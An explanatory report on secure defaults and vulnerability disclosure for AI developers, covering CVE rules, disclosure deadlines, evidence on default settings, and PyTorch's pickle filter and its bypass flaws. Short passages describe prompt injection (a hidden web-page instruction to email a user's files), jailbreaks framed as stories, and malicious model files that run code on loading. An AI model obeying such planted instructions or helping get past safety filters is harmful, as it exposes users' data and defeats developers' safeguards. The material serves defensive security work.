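# Secure defaults and vulnerability disclosure for AI system developers

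## What secure defaults and vulnerability disclosure are

Secure defaults and vulnerability disclosure are two long-standing practices in computer security. A product has secure defaults if it protects its users against common threats before they have changed anything. Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which people who find a weakness in a product tell its maker and, eventually, the public. Both practices were developed for ordinary software, and in 2023 security agencies from several countries asked the developers of AI systems to adopt them. Most of the existing practice applies to AI systems because much of what their developers ship is ordinary software, but it fits the behaviour of the models less well.

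### Settings and defaults

A setting is a choice that a program leaves to its user, and the default is the value the setting has until somebody changes it. For example, a word processor document can contain macros, which are small programs that automate chores such as filling in a table. Criminals have long used macros to hide harmful code in email attachments, so the maker of a word processor has to decide what happens by default when somebody opens a downloaded document that contains one.

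Protection against macros in downloaded documents is opt-in if the program runs them unless the user turns on a setting that blocks them. It is opt-out if the program blocks them until the user chooses to allow them. The maker can also make the secure behaviour the only option by building a program that never runs these macros and has no supported setting to change that.

A product is secure by default if its protection is on from the start, even if users can turn it off. A design that doesn't let users turn it off is stricter, because it still protects users who are in a hurry or copy a bad configuration from a web forum. But some offices rely on macros that arrive by email, and they would have to find another way of working.

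The argument for moving up this ladder is that customers often do nothing to protect themselves. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, advises software makers handling vulnerability reports not to assume that customers have put recommended protections in place. CISA had already set out the wider principle of shifting cybersecurity risk from customers to manufacturers in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), its guidance on security "by design and by default", issued with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from countries including Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom.

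### How coordinated disclosure works

Even a well-configured product will contain vulnerabilities, weaknesses that someone could exploit to break its security. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder reports the weakness privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the details then become public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The sequence below broadly follows the phases in CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*.

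Vulnerability disclosure works best if the maker prepares before anyone finds a weakness. In the 2026 guide, CISA and its American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners recommend that the maker publish a policy stating which systems researchers may test, which methods are off limits and where to send a report. The policy should include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules. Without one, a well-meaning researcher may face legal action under anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In return, researchers should exploit a weakness only as far as needed to confirm that it exists.

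The finder then sends a report, usually with a proof of concept, a short demonstration that the weakness is real. The agencies suggest that the maker reply within two or three business days and use a channel separate from customer support, whose staff may overlook the report or leak it by accident. The maker's staff then triage the report by checking whether they can reproduce the problem, judging how much harm it could do and deciding how urgent it is compared with everything else in the queue.

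The repair may be a patch, which is a change to the code, or a stopgap such as a different configuration. CISA and its partners advise the maker to let the finder check the repair and to search the rest of the product for the same kind of mistake. The maker then obtains a CVE record, a public entry with a unique number that identifies the vulnerability, and publishes an advisory explaining which versions are affected and what users should do. The agencies warn against silent fixes, which are updates that repair a vulnerability without mentioning it. Users are far less likely to install an update if they haven't been told why it matters. The deployer, the person or organisation that runs the software, is responsible for installing the update, and the system remains exposed until it is installed.

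The finder and the maker can often handle all this themselves. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in when the maker does not answer, when the two sides disagree, or when a vulnerable component is used in products from many companies that must all be ready on the same day. CISA does similar work and aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Its remit explicitly includes AI, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Coordination also carries a risk, because each additional participant might leak the information.

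### CVE records and who issues them

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. CVE numbers let a software maker, a journalist and a hospital's IT department be sure they are discussing the same weakness. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers and write the records. Many are software makers that number weaknesses in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws.

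Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, the authority with the closest claim to a product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body, called a Root, decides whether the vulnerability is genuine and, if so, directs another authority to number it. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that also acts as the programme's secretariat, is one of the authorities of last resort. It accepts requests from finders when the maker is not a numbering authority and either will not ask for a number or cannot be reached. After a numbering authority discloses a vulnerability it has numbered, it should publish the CVE record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

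A maker therefore cannot keep a vulnerability out of the catalogue by ignoring it, but it can leave the vulnerability unfixed. An authority should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that neither MITRE nor the numbering authorities help fix vulnerabilities.

The CVE rules also connect disclosure to defaults. Numbering authorities should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability, especially when it is surprising, poorly documented or open to direct attack. They should not do so when an authorised user has knowingly changed a safe setting to an unsafe one. A product can therefore receive a CVE record because a protection is off by default. However, authorities may decide that a consistently documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability, so a maker can sometimes avoid a record by clearly documenting an unsafe default instead of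 changing it. The CVE Program acknowledges that these judgements are difficult and likely to cause disputes.

### Why disclosure has deadlines

A disclosure deadline is the number of days a software maker has after a vulnerability is reported before its details become public. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products, adopted a 90-day deadline after more than a decade of letting makers choose the date. Before that change, many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the deadline and had published the details of only 95 without a patch available.

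Those figures include fixes that arrived in a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 reports since the grace period began in 2015, makers fixed 1,629, or about 85%, within the original 90 days. Project Zero also did not report a matching set of bugs without a deadline, so there is no control group to compare these results with. Still, the team saw one company respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates, as one would expect if the pressure worked.

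Deadlines also matter because secrecy does not last. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, an attacker who notices the same weakness is not bound by a date the finder and maker have agreed on. Language models have made such rediscovery more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security analyst, Himanshu Anand, who reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, but outsiders who had found the same class of bug broke it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

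If a maker misses a disclosure deadline, attackers can read about a weakness that users have no patch for. Project Zero has replied that its reports usually describe one link in a longer chain of attack, that turning a report into a working attack takes skill and time, and that a fix tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. The second point is now much weaker. Anand, with help from a language model, built a working attack from a published patch in 30 minutes, and Project Zero now thinks it reasonable to assume that attackers need no time for this step.

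Google Project Zero has concluded that disclosing bugs sooner makes users safer, and it will shorten its deadline in stages from 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The companies that receive its reports warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, and that software makers might neglect more serious bugs that came without a deadline. In IT Pro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins says he expects software maintainers to burn out and give up. Shorter deadlines help users only if software makers can produce good fixes faster, and it is uncertain whether small open-source projects can.

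CERT/CC does not name a correct number of days to wait before publishing a vulnerability. It suggests publishing early if attackers are already using the vulnerability or the vendor is acting in bad faith, and waiting if the vendor is making honest progress or the vulnerability threatens critical infrastructure. It also advises against hinting that an unpublished vulnerability exists, because the hint may be enough for a skilled reader to find it. Project Zero disagrees with that advice, and in 2025 it began a trial of announcing each report within a week of filing it, without technical details.

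### Vulnerabilities, flaws, hazards and incidents

AI systems go wrong in ways that the word "vulnerability" does not cover, so researchers have added broader terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The wording resembles CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers only security policies. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The paper defines "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", with the difference that safety engineers use "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability".

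If the server software behind a pharmacy chain's website chatbot lets a stranger read customers' conversations without a password, the software has a vulnerability. If a customer can talk the chatbot into recommending a dose above the developer's stated limit, the chatbot has a flaw, even though nobody has broken into anything. Sending the chatbot's advice straight to the dispensing counter with no pharmacist checking it is a hazard, even on days when every answer is right. The hazard becomes an incident when a customer takes the wrong dose and falls ill.

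### What is different about AI systems

Much of an AI system is conventional code. A program must open the files that store the model, and serving software runs the model and answers requests over a network. An agent adds a program that lets the model act, for instance by reading email or running commands. When one of these parts has a vulnerability, an engineer can find the faulty lines, change them and test that the attack no longer works. Every user who installs the update gets the same repair. The usual CVE rules apply, and numbering authorities may not refuse to assign a CVE number merely because the product involves AI.

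Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads and the system follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, an agent that summarises web pages might read a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger.

Developers try to train models to ignore prompt injections, and they can also limit the damage when a model obeys one. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks a process can reach. An agent that obeys a prompt injection inside a well-built sandbox cannot send out files that the sandbox stops it from opening. The sandbox is ordinary software, so engineers can patch it, and developers can make it opt-in, opt-out or mandatory.

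The model's own behaviour is harder to repair because no single line of code is responsible for it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually makes a weighted random choice among them, so it may refuse the same request nine times and comply on the tenth. These difficulties matter most for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce output its developer meant to block. For instance, a user might present a request for malicious code as part of a story.

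The developer can train the model on examples of the jailbreak or add a filter that checks inputs and outputs. Either step can make the jailbreak succeed less often, but a reworded version may still get through, and it is hard to say when the flaw is fixed.

The CVE system was not built for problems of this sort. Its rules count vulnerabilities partly by whether each one can be fixed independently, and it is unclear how that applies to two prompts that draw out the same forbidden answer. Under the same rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. That rule does not mention AI, but it seems to exclude most ways of bypassing a model's safety filter. A specific programming error in the filter would still count as a vulnerability.

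A jailbreak may work on models from several competing companies. Longpre and colleagues call such problems universal flaws. Ordinary software has a rough equivalent when many products contain the same faulty component, since one CVE number covers them all and one corrected version can serve every product. Rival models generally have no shared code to correct, so each developer has to learn of the problem and then adjust its own model or filter.

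Project Zero's defence of deadlines applies poorly to these cases. A software report often describes only part of an attack, whereas a jailbreak may be a complete attack that anyone can copy and paste. Users also can't count on a full fix soon after publication. These are good reasons to tell every affected developer privately before publishing the details. At present the finder has to do this, because companies that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default.

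## The 2023 international guidelines and the argument for a single secure setting

In the November 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and 21 other agencies asked AI developers to adopt both secure defaults and vulnerability disclosure. The agencies represent 18 countries, including Chile, Germany, Japan and Nigeria. Seventeen companies, universities and research institutes contributed, including some of the developers the guidelines address, such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

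The guidelines are advice, so a developer that ignores them breaks no law. CISA describes them as recommendations for all types of AI systems, not just the most advanced models. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, the NCSC's announcement, Claire W promised that the two lead agencies would review them regularly. CISA's wider campaign for secure software was also voluntary, although Axios described it in *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) as a step towards making software makers liable for vulnerabilities in their products. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has since made secure defaults a legal duty.

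### What the guidelines ask for

Under the heading "Make it easy for users to do the right things", the guidelines address providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system and release it under their own name. Providers should weigh the business benefit of each new setting against the security risks it introduces. Ideally, "the most secure setting will be integrated into the system ...". If users need to configure something, "the default option should be broadly secure against common threats". Providers should also tell users which parts of security users are responsible for.

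The fallback is weaker than the ideal, since "broadly secure" is less than "most secure" and "common threats" are not all threats. Elsewhere in the document, the NCSC and its partners ask providers to make the most secure option the default wherever settings exist. The difference could matter for an AI agent that browses the web. Its most secure setting might be no internet access, while a default that let it visit a short list of trusted sites would probably satisfy only the weaker wording.

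The passage closely follows CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the agency and its partners had updated a month earlier. That document covers software in general and includes the line "Ideally, a setting should not exist". It then recommends building the most secure setting into the product "by default", which a reader could take to mean that users may still change it. The AI guidelines replaced "by default" with "as the only option".

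Several other rules in the guidelines support this one. Providers should explain riskier capabilities to users and make them opt-in, so an email assistant that can send messages on its own would arrive with that ability turned off. They should also restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, such as changing files, and include automated updates by default in every product. Updates need more care in AI systems than in most software, because a change to the model, its data or its prompts can change how the whole system behaves. The agencies therefore advise providers to treat major updates like new versions and to let users try them in advance.

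The guidelines cover disclosure in a single paragraph, "Collect and share lessons learned". Providers should take part in information-sharing communities with industry, academia and governments, and keep channels open for feedback about security, including by giving researchers consent to look for vulnerabilities and report them. They should fix problems quickly and, when needed, alert the wider community, for example by publishing bulletins with complete "common vulnerability enumeration", which presumably means CVE records.

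The passage leaves most details of disclosure open. Consent is the core of a safe harbour, but the passage does not mention legal protection, which CISA includes in its general principles. It sets no time limit for replying to a researcher and no disclosure deadline. The phrases "as appropriate" and "when needed" let each provider decide what to share. Rival developers whose models have the same flaw are presumably part of the "wider community", but the agencies don't say so.

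### Why users should have fewer choices

In the guidelines, the NCSC and its partners argue that the providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand the risks of the systems they use. For example, a travel agency might buy a chatbot for its website from a software firm that rents the underlying model from an AI developer. The travel agency can't inspect the model and may not know that the developer exists.

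CISA makes a related point about hardening guides, the instructions customers follow to secure a product after buying it. Some are hard to find, and others assume that the reader is a security expert. Even with excellent guides, every customer would have to repeat work that the maker could do once.

Most evidence suggests that users don't protect themselves by routinely reviewing their settings. In *Do users change their settings?*, Spool (2011) described collecting the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users. The program had more than 150 settings, and fewer than 5% of the users had changed any of them. Automatic saving was off by default, and the users he interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for this. It was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, and nobody had told him what the real defaults should be.

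An older study, *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996), points the other way. It found that 92% of 101 WordPerfect users had customised the program. More than a third had changed how often it made backup copies, and about three quarters of those had chosen more frequent backups. Neither sample was random, since Spool relied on people willing to email him a file and the WordPerfect participants came from a database of registered users. The studies also counted different things, and many of the WordPerfect changes involved adding or removing buttons. Most of the customisation made people's work easier, whereas security settings often make it slightly harder, so this study is weak evidence that people would turn them on.

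Professional administrators also leave most settings alone. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues examined many thousands of installations of a commercial storage system, along with smaller samples from two popular open-source programs. Depending on the program, only 6.1% to 16.7% of settings had been set by most users, and up to 54.1% were seldom set.

Even unused settings make a product harder to test. Each on/off setting doubles the number of possible configurations, so ten settings give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Developers can test unrelated settings separately, so they rarely need to check every combination. But settings often interact, and real programs have far more than ten. Xu and colleagues counted 461 in the database program MySQL. Hadoop MapReduce, a data-processing program, went from 17 settings in 2006 to 173 in 2013.

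Settings also tend to accumulate. In the programs that Xu and colleagues studied, developers removed settings almost seven times more slowly than they added them. The researchers estimated that the storage company could remove 51.9% of its settings with little effect on existing customers. Google engineers report in Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #52*, a guide to writing efficient code, that settings only a few people will ever use get in the way of later improvements. Removing an on/off setting halves the number of possible configurations, and if developers keep the secure option, nobody can run the less secure half.

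A loosened setting can also harm people who have never used the product. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over home routers, cameras and video recorders. It tried to log in to each device with username and password pairs from a list of 62, relying heavily on default passwords that owners had never changed. The attackers then used the devices as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic until it stops working.

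Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that the malware infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Over five months they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. One series of attacks hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and PayPal. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. The owner of a hijacked camera in Vietnam had little reason to notice the attack, or to change a password to prevent it.

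In this case the secure behaviour can easily be the only option, because the maker can give every device its own password or require the owner to choose one during installation. CISA recommends both methods. Seven years after Mirai, the agency was still urging manufacturers to drop default passwords, according to the National Law Review. Antonakakis and colleagues warned that better passwords would be only a first step because attackers would turn to software vulnerabilities, as some already had. A variant of Mirai exploited a flaw in routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which repaired its customers' devices fairly quickly because it had an automatic update system.

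### What happened when companies changed the default

Cloud storage is a useful test of secure defaults because companies have often exposed private files by leaving storage open to the internet. In April 2023 Amazon's cloud service began blocking public access to new storage buckets by default, and Microsoft made a similar change for new storage accounts that November. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found in its *State of Cloud Security* study that the share of Microsoft storage containers that were effectively public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. It attributes much of the protection to the new defaults and calls such mechanisms "extremely powerful".

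The fall probably overstates how many exposed containers became safe. The new default applies to new accounts, so the public share can shrink as customers create more storage, even if old containers stay exposed for years. Awareness of the problem was also growing. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reported in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that adoption of public access blocks was levelling off. A 2025 study described in ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage.

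AI may be making these mistakes more common. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), AI-assisted development and autonomous agents are worsening familiar problems such as misconfigured systems and weak identity controls. The default is likely to matter even more when an agent sets up a server and no one reviews its choices.

The strongest numbers come from multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a prompt on a phone, in addition to a password. When Microsoft first offered it to organisations using its online office software, less than 2% of monthly active users had it, according to Miller (2025), an analyst who follows the company. In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on security defaults, a package that includes multi-factor authentication, for new customer organisations, though they could turn it off. Microsoft reports that it has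 enabled the package for 20 million customers on its free tier and that 94% of them have kept it.

The protection also seems to work. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022), writing as Microsoft's director of identity security, reported that the package protected more than 30 million organisations and that they experienced 80% less compromise than Microsoft's customers overall. Google turned on its own version for over 150 million people and saw a 50% decrease in compromised accounts, according to Google's *Making you safer with 2SV*.

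Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither figure comes from a randomised trial. Organisations that joined Microsoft's service after 2019 may have differed from older customers in ways that made them less attractive to attackers. The 2% and 94% figures also aren't directly comparable, because one counts users and the other counts customers. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

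Microsoft later extended the package to existing customers, whom the storage companies' new defaults had not covered. It started with organisations that had never changed a security setting. Weinert said their administrators could postpone the change for up to 14 days or refuse it. Multi-factor authentication was first optional and then on by default, and Microsoft says it is now mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud platform.

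### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to compare the three designs. Suppose 100,000 installations of a program use a feature that attackers can exploit unless a protection is on.

If the protection is off by default and 10% of users turn it on, 90,000 of 100,000 installations are exposed. If it is on by default and 5% turn it off, 5,000 are exposed. If a new version makes the protection mandatory and 2% of users refuse to install that version because they need the old behaviour, 2,000 are exposed, assuming none of them had turned on the protection in the old version.

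Changing the default protects 85,000 more installations, and removing the choice protects another 3,000. The second gain is less certain. It disappears if 5% of users stay on the old version instead of 2%, or if 3,000 of the 5,000 users who turn off the protection have another safeguard, such as a firewall that keeps strangers away from the program.

Users who stay on an old version also miss every later security fix. If attackers were two and a half times as likely to break into an outdated installation as into an up-to-date one without the protection, the two designs would lead to the same number of break-ins. Before removing a setting, a maker therefore needs a rough estimate of how many users would stay on the old version. A trial release or customer survey could provide one.

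### Objections to an only option

The most obvious objection to a fixed setting is that it blocks legitimate uses. A museum might keep photographs in cloud storage for anyone to download, and closing all storage to the public would break its website. Makers can sometimes solve this with a narrower feature, such as one that lets the museum publish a chosen folder and keep everything else private. CISA accepts that its advice may disrupt customers' work and says their input is critical, but it also wants security teams to be able to remove insecure features even if that breaks existing systems.

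Users who object can stop updating, as in the worked example. If the program is open source, they can also create a fork, a modified copy that they maintain themselves, without the protection. CISA reports that a significant number of customers do not keep their systems current, some because they fear an upgrade will break something. This is a good reason to make the change gradually. When Google engineers changed how many of their programs managed memory by default, a few programs began to need different amounts of computing resources. According to Abseil, a setting let those programs return to the old behaviour while the engineers investigated, and the rest kept the improvement. Such a temporary setting is useful during a transition, but makers need to set a date for removing it, or it becomes another permanent option to test.

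Offering only one setting also gives the maker more power over its customers. A printer company could block other firms' ink cartridges and call this a security measure, and customers would have no setting to turn the block off. The maker also judges whether a setting's business benefit justifies its risk. CISA's principles are in some tension here, because they say that ideally a setting should not exist but also that customers' senior executives should decide on security trade-offs.

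The executives have a good claim to make this decision if their own organisation bears the risk, but a much weaker one if a hijacked device would be used against strangers, as happened with Mirai. In either case, the maker should publicly explain which threat a fixed setting addresses, so that outside researchers can check whether the restriction is necessary.

Finally, a single setting can't suit everyone. A journalist whose government is trying to read her messages needs more protection than someone sharing recipes. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter on running large systems, describes one school of thought that it is useful to offer as many settings as possible. Defaults can also be wrong for a particular environment. Xu and colleagues examined 620 configuration problems reported by users, not limited to security failures, and found that 17.5% to 53.3%, depending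 on the program, arose because someone had wrongly kept a default value. Even Microsoft, in *Plan security defaults*, steers organisations with complex security requirements away from its standard package and towards policies they can adjust.

This objection is convincing against a product with no settings, but it does not rule out a fixed minimum level of protection. A maker can let the journalist choose stricter protection without letting anyone choose less than the minimum. The stricter settings would require more testing, but a user who never found them would still have the basic protection.

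### What "where feasible" has to mean

In the guidelines, "ideally" effectively means that makers should provide a single secure setting where feasible. The agencies do not say how to judge feasibility, and a maker could use "ideally" to excuse any setting it would rather keep. The evidence and objections above suggest a stricter reading.

A single secure setting is feasible if users can still do nearly all of their legitimate work, even if they have to do some of it differently. Few enough users must be likely to fork the program or stay on an old version that removing the choice would leave fewer people at risk than a secure default would. The setting must also be a sensible minimum almost everywhere people use the product. Complaints from a few customers don't make it infeasible, and neither does the cost of building a safer alternative, unless that cost is out of proportion to the harm.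 The maker should accept a higher cost when the harm would fall on outsiders.

If a product fails this test, the maker should fall back on a secure default. It can follow CISA's advice to replace the hardening guide with a "loosening guide", which explains in plain language the risks of each departure from the default. The maker should also repeat the test from time to time, because what is feasible can change. Few of Microsoft's customers used multi-factor authentication when it was optional, and years of having it on by default probably made it easier to require. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, is a harder case because its users had already saved large numbers of files in a format that could run code.

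## Model files that can run code: PyTorch and safetensors

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which developers share by uploading files. Loading such a file should be about as risky as opening a photograph, but with PyTorch it was much riskier for years because the library saved models in pickle, a format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch's developers have since added a filter for pickle files and turned it on by default. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, built a replacement format called safetensors that cannot hold instructions.

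### How loading a file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, from simple lists to trained models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Most of these instructions are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list.

Some instructions import a Python function by name and run it on inputs stored in the file. Complicated objects often need this, for example to call a function that reads a model's weights from elsewhere on the disk. However, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL*, the format allows almost any function that Python can reach, including one that sends commands to the operating system.

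An attacker can therefore take a working model and add an instruction that calls this function. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the added command would delete every file on the computer. The command runs during loading, before the victim uses the model. A less obvious command could open a back door and leave the model working normally.

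Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found models on Hugging Face with code that steals login details or gives the attacker control of the computer. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki mentions an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who attacked training on a large computer cluster. The intern's methods included hiding code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

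The danger has been public knowledge since 2011, and PyTorch's documentation acknowledged it. But according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, it was not common knowledge among people who work on machine learning.

### A filter for pickle files

In late 2022, PyTorch's developers added a `weights_only` option to `torch.load`, the function that opens saved models. With the option on, `torch.load` uses a stricter interpreter that lets a file use only the functions and object types on an allowlist, and stops with an error if it reaches any other name. The original change, described in *Add weights_only option to torch.load*, limited files to basic types such as numbers, text and lists, plus PyTorch's own types for holding weights.

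PyTorch's loading filter blocks everything that PyTorch's developers or the user have not approved, whether or not it is dangerous. Suppose somebody downloads three models. The first file contains only weights in PyTorch's own types, and it loads normally. The second also contains a command to copy the user's passwords, and loading stops before the command runs. The third contains weights and a harmless table made with NumPy, a popular library for numerical work. Loading stops again because the function that rebuilds the table isn't on the approved list.

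Model scanners mostly do the opposite and search files for functions known to be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues compared the two methods on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones. The weights-only loader blocked all 84 malicious models, while the scanner ModelScan missed nine and another scanner, ModelTracer, missed 40. But the loader also refused 95 of the harmless models, while ModelScan wrongly flagged 16 and ModelTracer none.

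Other scanners raise more false alarms. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses to label models on its site, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. People who see warnings on a quarter of safe files will probably learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues' scanner, which also examines how a file uses each function, caught all 92 malicious models in their own test set and flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. Attackers have had little time so far to look for ways around it.

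### Changing the default

The weights-only option was opt-in at first. PyTorch's developers began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change. They changed it in the nightly test builds in November 2024 and in the stable release, version 2.6, on 29 January 2025, more than two years after the option first appeared (PyTorch, 2025).

PyTorch's developers had good reason to move slowly, because the change broke working programs. Files that contain only plain weights still load, and the developers had long recommended saving models that way. But many people had saved the whole model object, which conveniently keeps the weights and a description of how to use them in one file. Those files now fail to load. Files with NumPy arrays or customised types of weights also fail until the user approves the functions they need.

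According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the error message suggests either adding the missing function to the allowlist or running `torch.load` again with `weights_only=False`. The second option removes the filter for that file, so any function in it can run, as before 2025. The message warns people to do this only with files from a trusted source, but it lists this option first, with the note that it "will likely succeed", which is tempting to somebody who just wants the model to work.

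Approving a single function is safer, but the user has to find out what an unfamiliar function does and whether an attacker could misuse it. For old files that contain a whole model object, PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False`. The protection is on by default, but some users have to turn it off to keep using their own work.

Administrators can also control the filter with two environment variables, which are settings that apply to every program started from the same place. One forces the filter on, even where a program's author has explicitly turned it off. The other turns the filter off, but only where the author has not made a choice. This is sensible because a company can impose the safe behaviour on all the software it runs but can't turn off protection that a programmer has asked for.

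### How many models the filter refuses

Before the change, nobody could be sure how many existing models it would affect. To find out, Kellas and colleagues measured model formats on Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025. They counted only repositories (project pages that hold a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The number of these repositories grew from 2,296 to 16,661.

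In March 2025, two and a half years after safetensors came out, about 44.9% of these popular repositories contained pickle files. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million at the start of the study, according to a summary of the same research in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The download figures overstate the danger, because about 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and many users may have loaded only that copy. Repositories with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

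The researchers then took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. They were able to download and analyse the models in 1,426 of them, and compared the functions each file used with PyTorch's allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model needed a function that was not on the list. These 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

The refusals seem to come from a few libraries. In the test with 252 harmless models, Kellas and colleagues used models from 16 software libraries. The filter refused all 95 models from four of these libraries and accepted every model from the other twelve. The four were flair, which analyses text, PyAnnote, which processes recordings of speech, and two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. If a few maintainers changed how their libraries save models, much of the problem with new files might go away.

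Some maintainers instead switched the protection off. The loading function in flair sets `weights_only=False` for the user, because flair's models would otherwise fail to load. One flair model, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its contents as suspicious, and the researchers had to read through its operations and flair's source code to confirm that it was harmless, which few users would do.

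In such a case, the maintainer opts out but users bear the risk. A user of flair may never see the setting and may assume PyTorch's new default applies. The maintainer hears complaints immediately if a model doesn't load, while an attack may never come and would harm somebody else if it did. Changing the default again would not help, since a default has no effect on code that sets the option explicitly.

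Programs further downstream can have the same problem. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a program that downloads a model flagged by scanners and loads it with `weights_only=False`. The program runs some checks before loading the model, but none test whether it is the right model or whether it is safe.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to refuse fewer harmless models. The tool reads a library's source code, works out which functions the library's models should need, and produces an allowlist for that library in a median of 14 seconds. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, while PyTorch's filter loaded 157. A longer allowlist also gives an attacker more functions to use, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody might build an attack from permitted functions alone.

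More recent figures suggest that pickle is becoming less common in new models. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The earlier study's 44.9% isn't directly comparable, because it also counted old repositories, where pickle was much more common. Still, the 929 repositories include models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular one had 7.2 million downloads a month.

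### Flaws in the filter

Two vulnerabilities have shown that a malicious file could get past the weights-only loader. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found both.

The first, CVE-2025-32434, arose because `torch.load` accepts several types of file and the filter did not cover all of them. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) describes how a file in TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model together with its program, could run an attacker's code even with `weights_only=True`. A comment on Red Hat Bugzilla (2025), a public bug tracker, describes the same gap for an old PyTorch file type that could only be loaded unsafely. The fix adds a check so that the filter no longer lets such files through.

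Zhou and Song reported the flaw to PyTorch, whose developers acknowledged it and fixed it in version 2.6. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, rates the flaw critical and dates the public advisory to 18 April 2025, 11 weeks after the release. During those weeks, an attacker could have worked out the flaw from the repaired code and used it against people who had turned on the option as a precaution in an older version. But version 2.6 also introduced the new default, so nobody who got the filter automatically had the faulty version.

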